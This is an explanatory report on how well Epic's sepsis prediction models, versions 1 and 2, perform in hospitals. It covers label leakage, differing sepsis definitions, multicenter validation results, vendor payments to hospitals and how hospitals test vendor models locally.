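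Singh attributed the gap between the two AUROC figures mainly to the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and that billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. Epic had also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognize sepsis. If nobody notices a patient's sepsis, the hospital may never bill for it, and the training data may then count that patient as not having sepsis.

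Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but he said its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or hospitals.

The earlier Colorado study fits this explanation. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, also used billing codes to identify sepsis. They found an AUROC of 0.73 across 8,206 hospitalizations, much closer to Epic's range. But sepsis was far more common in their data (18% of hospitalizations), and their patients may have differed in other ways, so the definition of sepsis may not fully explain why their result differed from Michigan's.

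A definition based on clinical criteria can date the onset of sepsis later than the point at which clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centers, using descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used set of criteria. A model could therefore raise an alert several hours before onset by Sepsis-3 and still be later than a good clinician. Michigan's definition was better than billing codes for finding sepsis that doctors had missed, but an alert before onset by that definition was not necessarily useful.

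### Antibiotic orders as a predictor

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders antibiotics. At 9:15 the software recalculates the score, which rises past the threshold because of the order. At 10:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher looking back at the record would credit the model with a 45-minute warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose.

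Researchers call this label leakage, because the model's inputs contain information about the answer. Laboratory tests can also cause it, since doctors often order certain tests because they suspect sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues measured the problem at Michigan Medicine, using 77,582 hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then repeated this with earlier cutoffs. The earliest was the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during severe sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these signs came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

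| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians showed any suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

*Source: Kamran and colleagues. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are for a threshold of 6.*

The same model at the same hospital could look very good or useless, depending on which scores the researchers counted. When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis, the model did no better than guessing.

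Label leakage explains only part of the drop, because any model has less data to work with earlier in a stay. The typical sepsis patient's record held 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that excluded clinicians' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15, which suggests that Epic's model did rely on clinicians' decisions. The simple model had nearly matched Epic's before the criteria were met.

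The 0.47 does not necessarily mean the model ranked patients backwards. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about 5 hours after admission, while the others typically stayed for 86 hours. A longer stay produces more scores and so more chances of a high one, which could have pushed the result slightly below 0.5.

Epic replied that several organizations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published evidence of benefits to patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Epic's revised model changes two features that the Michigan researchers had criticized. It relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, according to internal company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

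### Results at other hospitals

Both Michigan studies came from one health system and covered overlapping periods. A larger study included more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

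*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists the AUROC at each hospital. The values ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the best was below Epic's range. The model was only slightly better than guessing at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of encounters. Its two best results came from hospitals with rates of 4% to 5%.

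A higher rate of sepsis does not lower AUROC by itself. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that the model might be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases. With only nine hospitals, the pattern is suggestive at best, but if it holds, the model performs worst where sepsis is most common.

The review pooled these nine results with the two from Michigan and got an AUROC of 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70). The results varied a lot, and all eleven came from two groups of hospitals. The pooled figure is good evidence that Epic's range was too high for many hospitals, but it is a poor predictor of how the model would perform at any particular one.

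Emergency departments are a different setting because patients arrive with little recent data and many have not yet been diagnosed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers all 145,885 adult emergency visits to two public hospitals in Houston in 2023. The software, using a threshold of 6, alerted staff in 7,183 of them. Of the flagged patients, 31% had sepsis at some point during their hospital stay, and the alerts covered 41% of all sepsis cases.

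The timing of the alerts was much worse, with a median lead time of zero minutes. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after sepsis had begun. Only 550 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, about 10%, developed it within six hours after an alert. The researchers report a sensitivity of 14.7% for that window, but their calculation leaves out 1,703 flagged patients whose sepsis began outside it.

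Some of the delay may have occurred because the hospitals displayed the alert only when someone opened the patient's chart. The alerts were also live during the study, so they could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that formed part of the study's definition of sepsis. That would have made the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers could not measure whether the alerts changed patients' outcomes.

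In Colorado, Bennett and colleagues found that version 1 of Epic's model did better than the early warning score the hospitals already used, which nurses filed every four hours. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the older score, and a positive predictive value of 44%, compared with 33%. But it typically reached the alert threshold 7 hours after the patient's first lactate test, so clinicians may already have been attending to some of those patients.

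### The MetroHealth trial

All of these studies tested how well the model predicted sepsis. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, tested whether patients fared better when clinicians saw the model's alerts. Between August and December 2019, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned emergency patients to two groups. Clinicians saw the alerts for 285 patients. For the other 313, the software recorded the time of each alert but did not show it.

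Patients in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Epic (2021) noted that the study found no increase in harmful interventions, such as giving too much fluid.

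This trial is the best evidence in the model's favor. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the alert group had healthier patients to begin with, and the trial measured outcomes that matter to patients. But it took place in one emergency department with fewer than 600 patients, and it ended early because the results looked good, as Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overstate it. She also credited MetroHealth's team-based workflow, in which the alert was only the first step. We cannot tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from the model's accuracy and how much from the team's response, or whether a simpler score would have worked as well.

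Tarabichi argued that the Michigan study measured how the model performs, when the more important question is whether a physician does better with it. This distinction helps explain how a model with a poor AUROC could still speed up treatment. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a lactate test and move on to another patient before starting antibiotics. An alert could then prompt the doctor or a pharmacist to start treatment. Kamran and colleagues excluded every score after the first such order, so their test did not count this kind of help. The MetroHealth result is consistent with a model that speeds up treatment of suspected sepsis without finding many unsuspected cases.

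Results from other hospitals are mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics with Epic's model. Epic said sepsis deaths fell by 22% at Prisma Health in South Carolina after it adopted the model, and by 7% at Yale. An Epic spokesperson had earlier given the Prisma figure as 4%. Both Prisma figures could be correct if 22% is the relative fall and 4% is the fall in percentage points, since a drop from 18% to 14% is a relative fall of 22%. Hospitals often adopt a sepsis model as part of a broader effort to improve sepsis care, so these figures can't show how much of the change was due to the model.

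### Confidential documents and payments

Epic's performance figures for the model came from documents it shared with customers. The Michigan researchers complained that the growth of proprietary models had created "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents" that might not reflect how the models perform in practice. Epic rejected the suggestion of secrecy. It told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems, and that customers could find accuracy figures and training details on its UserWeb site.

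That gave customers a good deal of information, but it did not let the public or outside researchers check Epic's figures. Before 2021, even a customer who looked up the AUROC had almost no published results to compare it with.

In July 2021, the health news site STAT published an investigation into Epic's algorithms. Employees of several major health systems told STAT that the sepsis model routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance and often raised false alarms (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*). Some hospitals reported benefits after refining the model, but this took them at least a year. STAT concluded that Epic's business goals were "clashing with the need for careful, independent review of algorithms" (quoted in Mind Matters, *An Epic Failure*, 2021).

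STAT also reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million through its Honor Roll program, started in 2017, for adopting its predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades. Glenn Cohen, who directs a health law center at Harvard, pointed out that adoption rates mean less if the vendor is paying for adoption. He also said that Epic had not published the criteria for the awards or how it calculated them.

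Epic replied that the program was voluntary and that it did not charge for the sepsis model. It said hospitals that joined had to use a model for early prediction of sepsis, but could choose another vendor's or build their own.

This defense matters because it means Epic did not pay hospitals specifically to choose its sepsis model. Even so, a hospital that wanted the grant needed one, and Epic's was free and already in its software. It is unclear how many hospitals adopted the model for this reason. The program continues, and the grants can be large. FMOL Health in Louisiana received $755,000 and Temple Health in Philadelphia $418,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026).

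### Use before testing

At least four years passed between the first hospitals' use of version 1 and the first independent test. The Michigan researchers blamed the ease of adding such models to the EHR and loose federal regulation. Any hospital that ran the model had the model's scores and its own patients' outcomes, which is most of what a researcher needs to repeat the Michigan study. But a hospital also needs people who can do the analysis and has little reason to publish the results, which also contributed to the delay. An editorial published with the Michigan study urged health systems to support data scientists to do such analyses.

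Singh thought Epic's role called for extra scrutiny. He praised the company for letting hospitals run their own models in its software, but noted that it both runs the app store for its platform and develops models itself. Some hospitals would probably have asked for outside evidence before buying a third party's model, but Epic's customers could just switch on Epic's.

The model continued to spread after the Michigan results were published. Harris Health, which runs the two Houston hospitals, switched on version 1 in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan study and a month after Epic released version 2. Its researchers published their evaluation in November 2024, when staff had been receiving the alerts for nearly two years.

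## Did the revised sepsis model fix the faults?

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model ranks patients by risk more accurately than version 1, and it mostly keeps that accuracy when researchers count only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis. But most of its alerts are still false alarms, its performance varies widely between hospitals, and researchers have not shown that it saves lives.

### What Epic changed

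Epic began developing the new model in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review, four months before the Michigan team published its critical study. The revision changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis, and how hospitals fit the model to their own patients.

Version 2 replaced version 1's weighted sum of inputs with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 110 and whether the patient is over 70. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model can therefore learn that a fast pulse matters more in some patients than in others, which a weighted sum can't do. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a paper by Tufts Medical Center researchers, reports that Epic considered about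 900 variables and ended up with 66 features.

Epic trained version 1 on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. For version 2 it used Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers usually count an infection as suspected when clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics. The new definition no longer depends on billing, but it still depends partly on clinicians, because a patient whom nobody tests or treats for infection never counts as having sepsis.

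A hospital fits the model locally by matching Epic's inputs to its own records and training the model on past patients. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, used about 250,000 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) from early 2023, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Hospitals can skip this step and run a "global" version.

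### Results at four health systems

The largest test of version 2 came out in February 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues) covered 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. The team included Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study critical of version 1, and Yasir Tarabichi, who ran the MetroHealth trial that favored it.

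All four systems trained the model on their own patients before switching it on. The software then calculated scores from both versions every 15 minutes, but only version 2 triggered alerts. In all, 7,401 encounters (3.3%) met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The comparison between sites used the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
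| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

*Source: Wong and colleagues. Each encounter counts once.*

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. This time, outside researchers got results close to Epic's, slightly below that range at Michigan and above it at two other sites.

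Version 2 also did better than version 1 at every site and threshold. On the same encounters, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at 60% sensitivity, a positive predictive value of 0.07 to 0.14. Staff would have had to check 7 to 14 flagged patients to find one sepsis case with version 1, compared with 4 to 8 with version 2.

The comparison may slightly favor version 2 because clinicians saw only its alerts, which could have prompted some of the orders that count toward the definition of sepsis. The effect is probably small, since sepsis rates did not change after the switch, and the Tufts and Mass General Brigham researchers, who tested version 2 without showing clinicians its scores, found similar AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.89.

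The revised model's results still varied widely between hospital systems in the four-system study, even though all four had trained it locally. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson cited the study as independent validation and said that local training was designed to address variation between sites.

Wong and colleagues think version 2 is better at detecting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops in the hospital. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, compared with fewer than half at Michigan and OHSU. Michigan and OHSU also treat more complex patients.

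Testing a model on many patients who are never admitted can make it look better than it would on a hospital ward. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Picking out the one admitted patient in ten who will develop sepsis is much harder than ranking a patient with pneumonia above one with a sprained ankle, which a triage nurse can also do.

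A hospital can't safely copy another's threshold either. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, according to the Tufts researchers. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. It can also work very differently across age groups in the same hospital. At Tufts, it flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but missed 65% of those with it.

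### Patients left out of the first hour

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour until the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available. In Epic's own tests, these early scores had varied too much. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour without a blood count. That removed 9.8% of sepsis encounters at Emory, 15.4% at OHSU, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

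The exclusion is reasonable for testing the model as Epic intends hospitals to use it, but the 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining patients. Counting the excluded patients as missed would lower sensitivity to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Many of them were already visibly ill on arrival, so an alert might not have helped much. Still, a hospital's emergency staff need to recognize sepsis in these patients without the model.

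### What the figures mean for 1,000 encounters

At Michigan, 4.1% of the remaining encounters involved sepsis. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83, the formula for positive predictive value gives:

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) ÷ [(0.60 × 0.041) + (0.17 × 0.959)] = 0.0246 ÷ 0.1876 ≈ 0.13

Of 1,000 such encounters, 41 involve sepsis. The model flags about 25 of them and misses 16. It also flags about 163 of the 959 encounters without sepsis. Staff therefore have to check about 188 patients to find 25 cases, or seven to eight for each case.

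The next table keeps Michigan's sensitivity and specificity and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Sepsis cases per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 18 | 11 | 167 | 6% |
| 4.1% | 41 | 25 | 163 | 13% |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 153 | 28% |

When sepsis is rarer, a model has fewer real cases to find but raises almost as many false alarms, so its positive predictive value falls. At MetroHealth, where prevalence was 1.8%, the positive predictive value was still 20%, rather than the 6% that Michigan's sensitivity and specificity would have given. This is because specificity at MetroHealth was 0.96, so the model flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. A modest gain in specificity can remove most of the false alarms when a condition is rare.

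A hospital can use the formula to estimate its alert burden, but it needs the model's local sensitivity and specificity as well as the local prevalence of sepsis. Michigan and OHSU, which had the most sepsis, also had the lowest specificity.

### Does version 2 warn clinicians earlier?

At Michigan, version 1 did no better than guessing when researchers counted only the scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues ran a similar test on version 2, counting only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body culture. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 and stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 2 also did better than version 1 on this test.

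Among sepsis patients whom the model flagged, its alert came a median of 1.4 hours before clinicians' first order at Emory, 3.2 at MetroHealth, 3.4 at OHSU and 7.1 at Michigan. At OHSU, at least a quarter of these patients got no advance warning. Even so, these results are good evidence that version 2 depends much less on decisions clinicians have already made.

Results from Mass General Brigham mostly agree. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, the researchers found no drop in AUROC when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They concluded that the model's performance had not degraded significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. Doctors tend to order lactate tests for patients who look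 seriously ill, so this analysis may have left a sicker group of patients who are harder to rank by risk. That would explain some of the drop even if no alerts were late.

In all of these tests, the researchers applied Sepsis-3 in a way that counted only patients who eventually got cultures and antibiotics. The results can therefore show that version 2 often flags patients before their doctors act, but not whether it finds patients whose sepsis would otherwise go untreated.

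### Counting patients or counting scores

The same model can have a positive predictive value of 13% or less than 2% at the same hospital, depending on what the researchers count. Suppose a patient develops sepsis 40 hours after arrival. By then the software has calculated about 160 scores, and the score has briefly crossed the threshold at hours 3 and 38. A patient-level analysis counts this patient as one success.

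A prediction-level analysis evaluates every score separately. With a four-hour time horizon, a high score is correct only if sepsis began within the next four hours. The high score at hour 3 now counts as a false alarm, and the one at hour 38 is correct. Every low score between hours 36 and 40 counts as a miss, even though the software had flagged the patient.

At Michigan's threshold, Wong and colleagues found that sensitivity fell from 60% to 25% when they counted individual scores instead of patients. Only about one in 69 flagged scores came within four hours of sepsis. Specificity rose from 83% to 96%, because a patient who never gets sepsis but crosses the threshold once is a false positive in the per-patient analysis and may contribute hundreds of correct low scores to the per-score analysis.

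The share of flags that were correct also depended on the time horizon. Across the four systems, there were 24 to 69 flagged scores for each correct one with a four-hour horizon, 21 to 35 with a 12-hour horizon, and 4 to 8 when sepsis could occur at any time during the stay. A longer horizon allows more time for sepsis to occur after a flag, but staff learn less from the flag about how urgently they need to act.

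In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, pausing alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

The Tufts researchers compared the two methods using 31,951 hospitalizations and emergency visits at three hospitals between August and October 2024. They tested the global version of the model at a threshold of 25.

| Tufts result | Patient level | Prediction level |
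|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

*Source: Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis.*

One study of the model argues that patient-level testing makes it look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, the study's patient-level analysis used only the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so any earlier false alarms were not counted. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

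The prediction-level AUROC of 0.62 at Tufts is much lower than those in the other studies. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour horizon, and the Mass General Brigham team found 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon. Tufts had not trained the model on its own patients, which may explain part of the gap.

The method probably explains some of it too. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, so pooling all scores would raise a model's measured performance if it scored patients higher on arrival than on their third day. The Tufts researchers avoided this by calculating performance separately for each hour after admission and averaging the results, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay.

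When the researchers muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence the software just before sepsis begins. That danger is real, but the figure probably exaggerates the harm, because the software mutes alerts only for patients it has just flagged, and a nurse who received the first alert may still be watching them.

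Patient-level figures are useful if a hospital wants to put high-risk patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay. A nurse interrupted by an alert needs to know how likely the patient is to develop sepsis in the next few hours, and the prediction-level figure is closer to that.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Both the Tufts team and Wong and colleagues tested version 2 against forms of Sepsis-3, the definition Epic had trained it on. The Mass General Brigham researchers also tested it against SEP-1 and the Adult Sepsis Event, using 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals between March and August 2024. SEP-1 is the basis for federal reporting on the quality of sepsis care and requires at least two signs of widespread inflammation along with organ damage. The Adult Sepsis Event is the CDC's surveillance definition and requires organ damage, a culture and several days of antibiotics.

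| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

*Source: Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions. The last two columns use thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.*

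The model ranked patients best under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but its flags were right more often under Sepsis-3. Fewer than half as many encounters met SEP-1 as met Sepsis-3, so more of the flagged patients did not meet SEP-1. Depending on the definition, a vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model at the same hospitals over the same months.

The choice of definition also affects comparisons between the two versions. The first Michigan study tested version 1 against different criteria from those used for version 2, so subtracting its AUROC of 0.63 from a version 2 result would misstate the improvement. It is safest to compare both versions on the same patients, as the four-system study did. Currey and Tarabichi also did this in 2025, in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. Using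 Sepsis-3, they found an AUROC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1.

### Why version 1 is still in use

In May 2025, 125 healthcare organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2, according to figures Epic gave the Mass General Brigham researchers. By August, almost three years after its release, version 2 had reached 95 organizations with 731 hospitals, but more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

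Even Michigan kept using version 1 for sepsis alerts until late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had criticized it.

Neither study explains why so many organizations stayed with version 1, but switching takes work. A hospital has to match the new inputs to its records, usually train the model, and choose a new threshold. The old thresholds of 5 to 8 are too low, because at Mass General Brigham even a threshold of 9 on version 2 would have flagged 21% of all encounters. A hospital that does not test its models may also not know that version 1 performs badly, since the alerts keep arriving as before.

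The results at all four systems give large hospitals with research teams good reason to switch. The case for switching is less certain for a small hospital that can't train the model locally. The Tufts result suggests the global version can still rank patients well when each patient counts once, but the researchers did not run version 1 alongside it.

### Better predictions and patients' outcomes

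More accurate predictions help patients only if staff respond to them and the response improves care. The predictions could cause harm if doctors give unnecessary antibiotics to the many patients flagged by mistake. At Mass General Brigham, the model's positive predictive value never rose above 50%, even at very high thresholds. The researchers found that the model offered a benefit only where false alarms had minor consequences. That makes it better suited to prompting a nurse to take a second look than to starting treatment automatically.

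None of the three studies can show whether patients benefited. Wong and colleagues did not design theirs to measure deaths or other outcomes, and the Tufts and Mass General Brigham teams hid the scores from clinicians.

The preprint *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports outcomes at one health system after clinicians began seeing the alerts in August 2024. It compares outcomes for 14,254 inpatient encounters over the following four months with those expected without the model, based on 86,884 earlier encounters. Mortality was 1.21%, compared with an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use was lower, at 43.5% compared with 47.0%, which is some evidence against the worry about overtreatment.

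These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the model saved lives. A third fewer deaths among all inpatients, most of whom never had sepsis, is a very large effect to attribute to a sepsis alert. The number of encounters also fell from about 195 a day in the first period to 111 a day in the second, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not account for. The preprint uses a name for the model that Epic applies to both versions, so the results may not be about version 2.

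Older evidence has similar weaknesses. Cull and colleagues (2023) reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital after an alert based on version 1 was introduced. But they identified sepsis from billing codes, so if the alert led doctors to diagnose more cases of mild sepsis, the death rate among sepsis patients would have fallen even if no lives were saved. Epic (2019) credited early treatment, aided by a predictive model, with a 20% fall in mortality at Lee Health in Florida, but it measured that fall from 2015, three years before it released version 1.

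The randomized MetroHealth trial is stronger evidence, but it tested version 1. The difference in hospital deaths between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), according to Hospital Healthcare Europe. In a randomized trial in Thailand, a sepsis alert from another developer raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. In the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the studies that reported effects on sepsis deaths were not randomized.

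A hospital still using version 1 could provide better evidence when it switches. It could introduce version 2 on randomly chosen wards first, then compare deaths, time to antibiotics and unnecessary treatment between those wards and the ones still using version 1.

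## Who tests vendor models inside hospitals?

Hospitals usually have to test vendor models on their own patients themselves. Most US hospitals with predictive models say they do some of this work, but in 2024 fewer than half had checked most of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas test less than well-resourced health systems. Epic gives away software that makes predictive models easier to test. Generative features are harder to test because many different texts can be acceptable. Epic's Curiosity models make so many kinds of prediction that a hospital would have to test each use separately.

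### The steps of a local test

A hospital that wants to use its vendor's sepsis model should first run it silently, with the software scoring patients on live data but the staff treating them unable to see the results. A test on old records can miss practical faults, such as a laboratory result that reaches the model two hours late. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of sepsis prediction after abdominal surgery, recommends using a silent phase to measure accuracy and to check that data arrive in time, that the system runs reliably and that the alerts would suit the way staff work. Hiding the scores also makes the test more reliable, because a visible alert may change a patient's treatment and therefore the outcome used to judge the model.

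The silent run has to last long enough to collect cases. If a model catches 60% of sepsis cases, the margin of error around that figure after 100 cases is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points either way

A hospital with 40 sepsis cases a month would reach 100 cases in two and a half months, while one with five a month would need 20 months. Hiring a data scientist would not shorten that wait for small hospitals.

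The hospital also has to define the outcome, ideally before anyone looks at the scores. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC of Epic's second model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three definitions of sepsis was used. Clinicians should choose the definition, and an analyst then writes a query to find the cases and when each one began. For sepsis, the query should also find when doctors first ordered cultures or antibiotics, so that the hospital can measure how well the model performed before they suspected sepsis.

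Once the hospital has matched scores to outcomes, it can choose a threshold by comparing how many cases each one would miss with how many patients it would flag. It should then check that threshold in different groups of patients, where small numbers again make the results imprecise. If only 10 of the 100 sepsis cases were patients on dialysis, the margin of error for that group would be about 30 percentage points.

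The threshold also determines how many alerts staff have to check. Epic's second sepsis model flagged about 188 of every 1,000 encounters at Michigan. At that rate, a hospital with 100 encounters a day would have about 19 patients to check, which would take a nurse roughly three hours if each check took ten minutes.

After launch, the hospital has to keep measuring the model's performance. Performance can shift as patients, local pathogens and laboratory practices change, according to *From microscopy to antimicrobial decisions*, which recommends regular audits of important subgroups and of harm to patients, such as missed bloodstream infections. Live monitoring is harder to interpret than a silent test, because if a nurse responds to an alert and keeps the patient from getting worse, the record may show a false alarm. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, also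 wants hospitals to plan how to identify and track safety events involving AI.

| Step | Staff | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | IT staff who can turn on scoring and hide the output | Live inputs and time-stamped scores |
| Outcome definition | Specialist clinicians and an analyst | Diagnoses, test results and orders, with times |
| Threshold | Clinical leaders and a data scientist | Scores matched to outcomes |
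| Subgroups | A data scientist and clinicians who know the patients | Age, sex, race, department and major illnesses |
| Alert burden | The nurses and doctors who would get the alerts | Every threshold crossing, and staffing levels |
| Monitoring | A named person in charge and an analyst, for as long as the model runs | New scores and outcomes, staff responses and safety reports |

### How many hospitals test their models

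The American Hospital Association's technology survey also asked hospitals what proportion of their predictive models they had evaluated on their own data. The table shows what percentage of hospitals with predictive models had done each check on most or all of those models.

| Check | 2023 (Huang) | 2024 (Huang) | 2024 (Everson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
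| Monitoring after launch | – | 58.1% | 53.3% |

*Sources: Huang and colleagues; Everson and colleagues.*

The two 2024 columns come from the same survey but differ by four to five points, probably because the two teams selected and weighted hospitals differently. Huang and colleagues used one method for both years, so the rise from 2023 to 2024 is probably real, but its size is less certain than the decimals suggest.

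Everson and colleagues also found that 46.7% of hospitals had done all three checks on most or all of their models, 20.7% had done one or two, and 32.6% had done none on that many. The last group would include a hospital that checked a third of its models as well as one that checked none.

Among hospitals that had done none of the checks on most of their models, 28.2% also used generative AI within their EHR. Based on the study's figures, they made up about 23% of all hospitals that used both kinds of AI. Among hospitals that had done all three checks, 40.2% already used generative AI and another 40.2% planned to use it the following year. Careful hospitals may take longer to adopt new tools, though the survey can't show why some waited.

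Testing also depends on resources. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites an analysis of 2,425 hospitals in which 61% of those using predictive models tested accuracy locally and 44% tested for bias. Rates were significantly higher at well-resourced health systems than at critical access hospitals, rural hospitals and hospitals in areas of high social deprivation, many of which have the greatest need for models built elsewhere.

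*Validation and Trust* (2026), a newer but much smaller survey by the Pittsburgh health system UPMC and KLAS Research, covers just over two dozen health system leaders. Of these, 92% said their organization evaluates third-party AI tools before deployment, but their methods ranged from formal protocols to limited pilots and informal checks. Only 44% had a dedicated data platform or environment for testing. The leaders named limited resources, too little time and too few specialists as the main barriers to adopting AI, and they did not agree on how to measure success.

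With so few respondents, one answer changes a result by about four percentage points. UPMC also has an interest in the subject, since it promotes its own testing platform, Ahavi, alongside the report. The 92% covers third-party tools, and a hospital might test an unfamiliar company's product but still switch on its EHR vendor's model without testing it.

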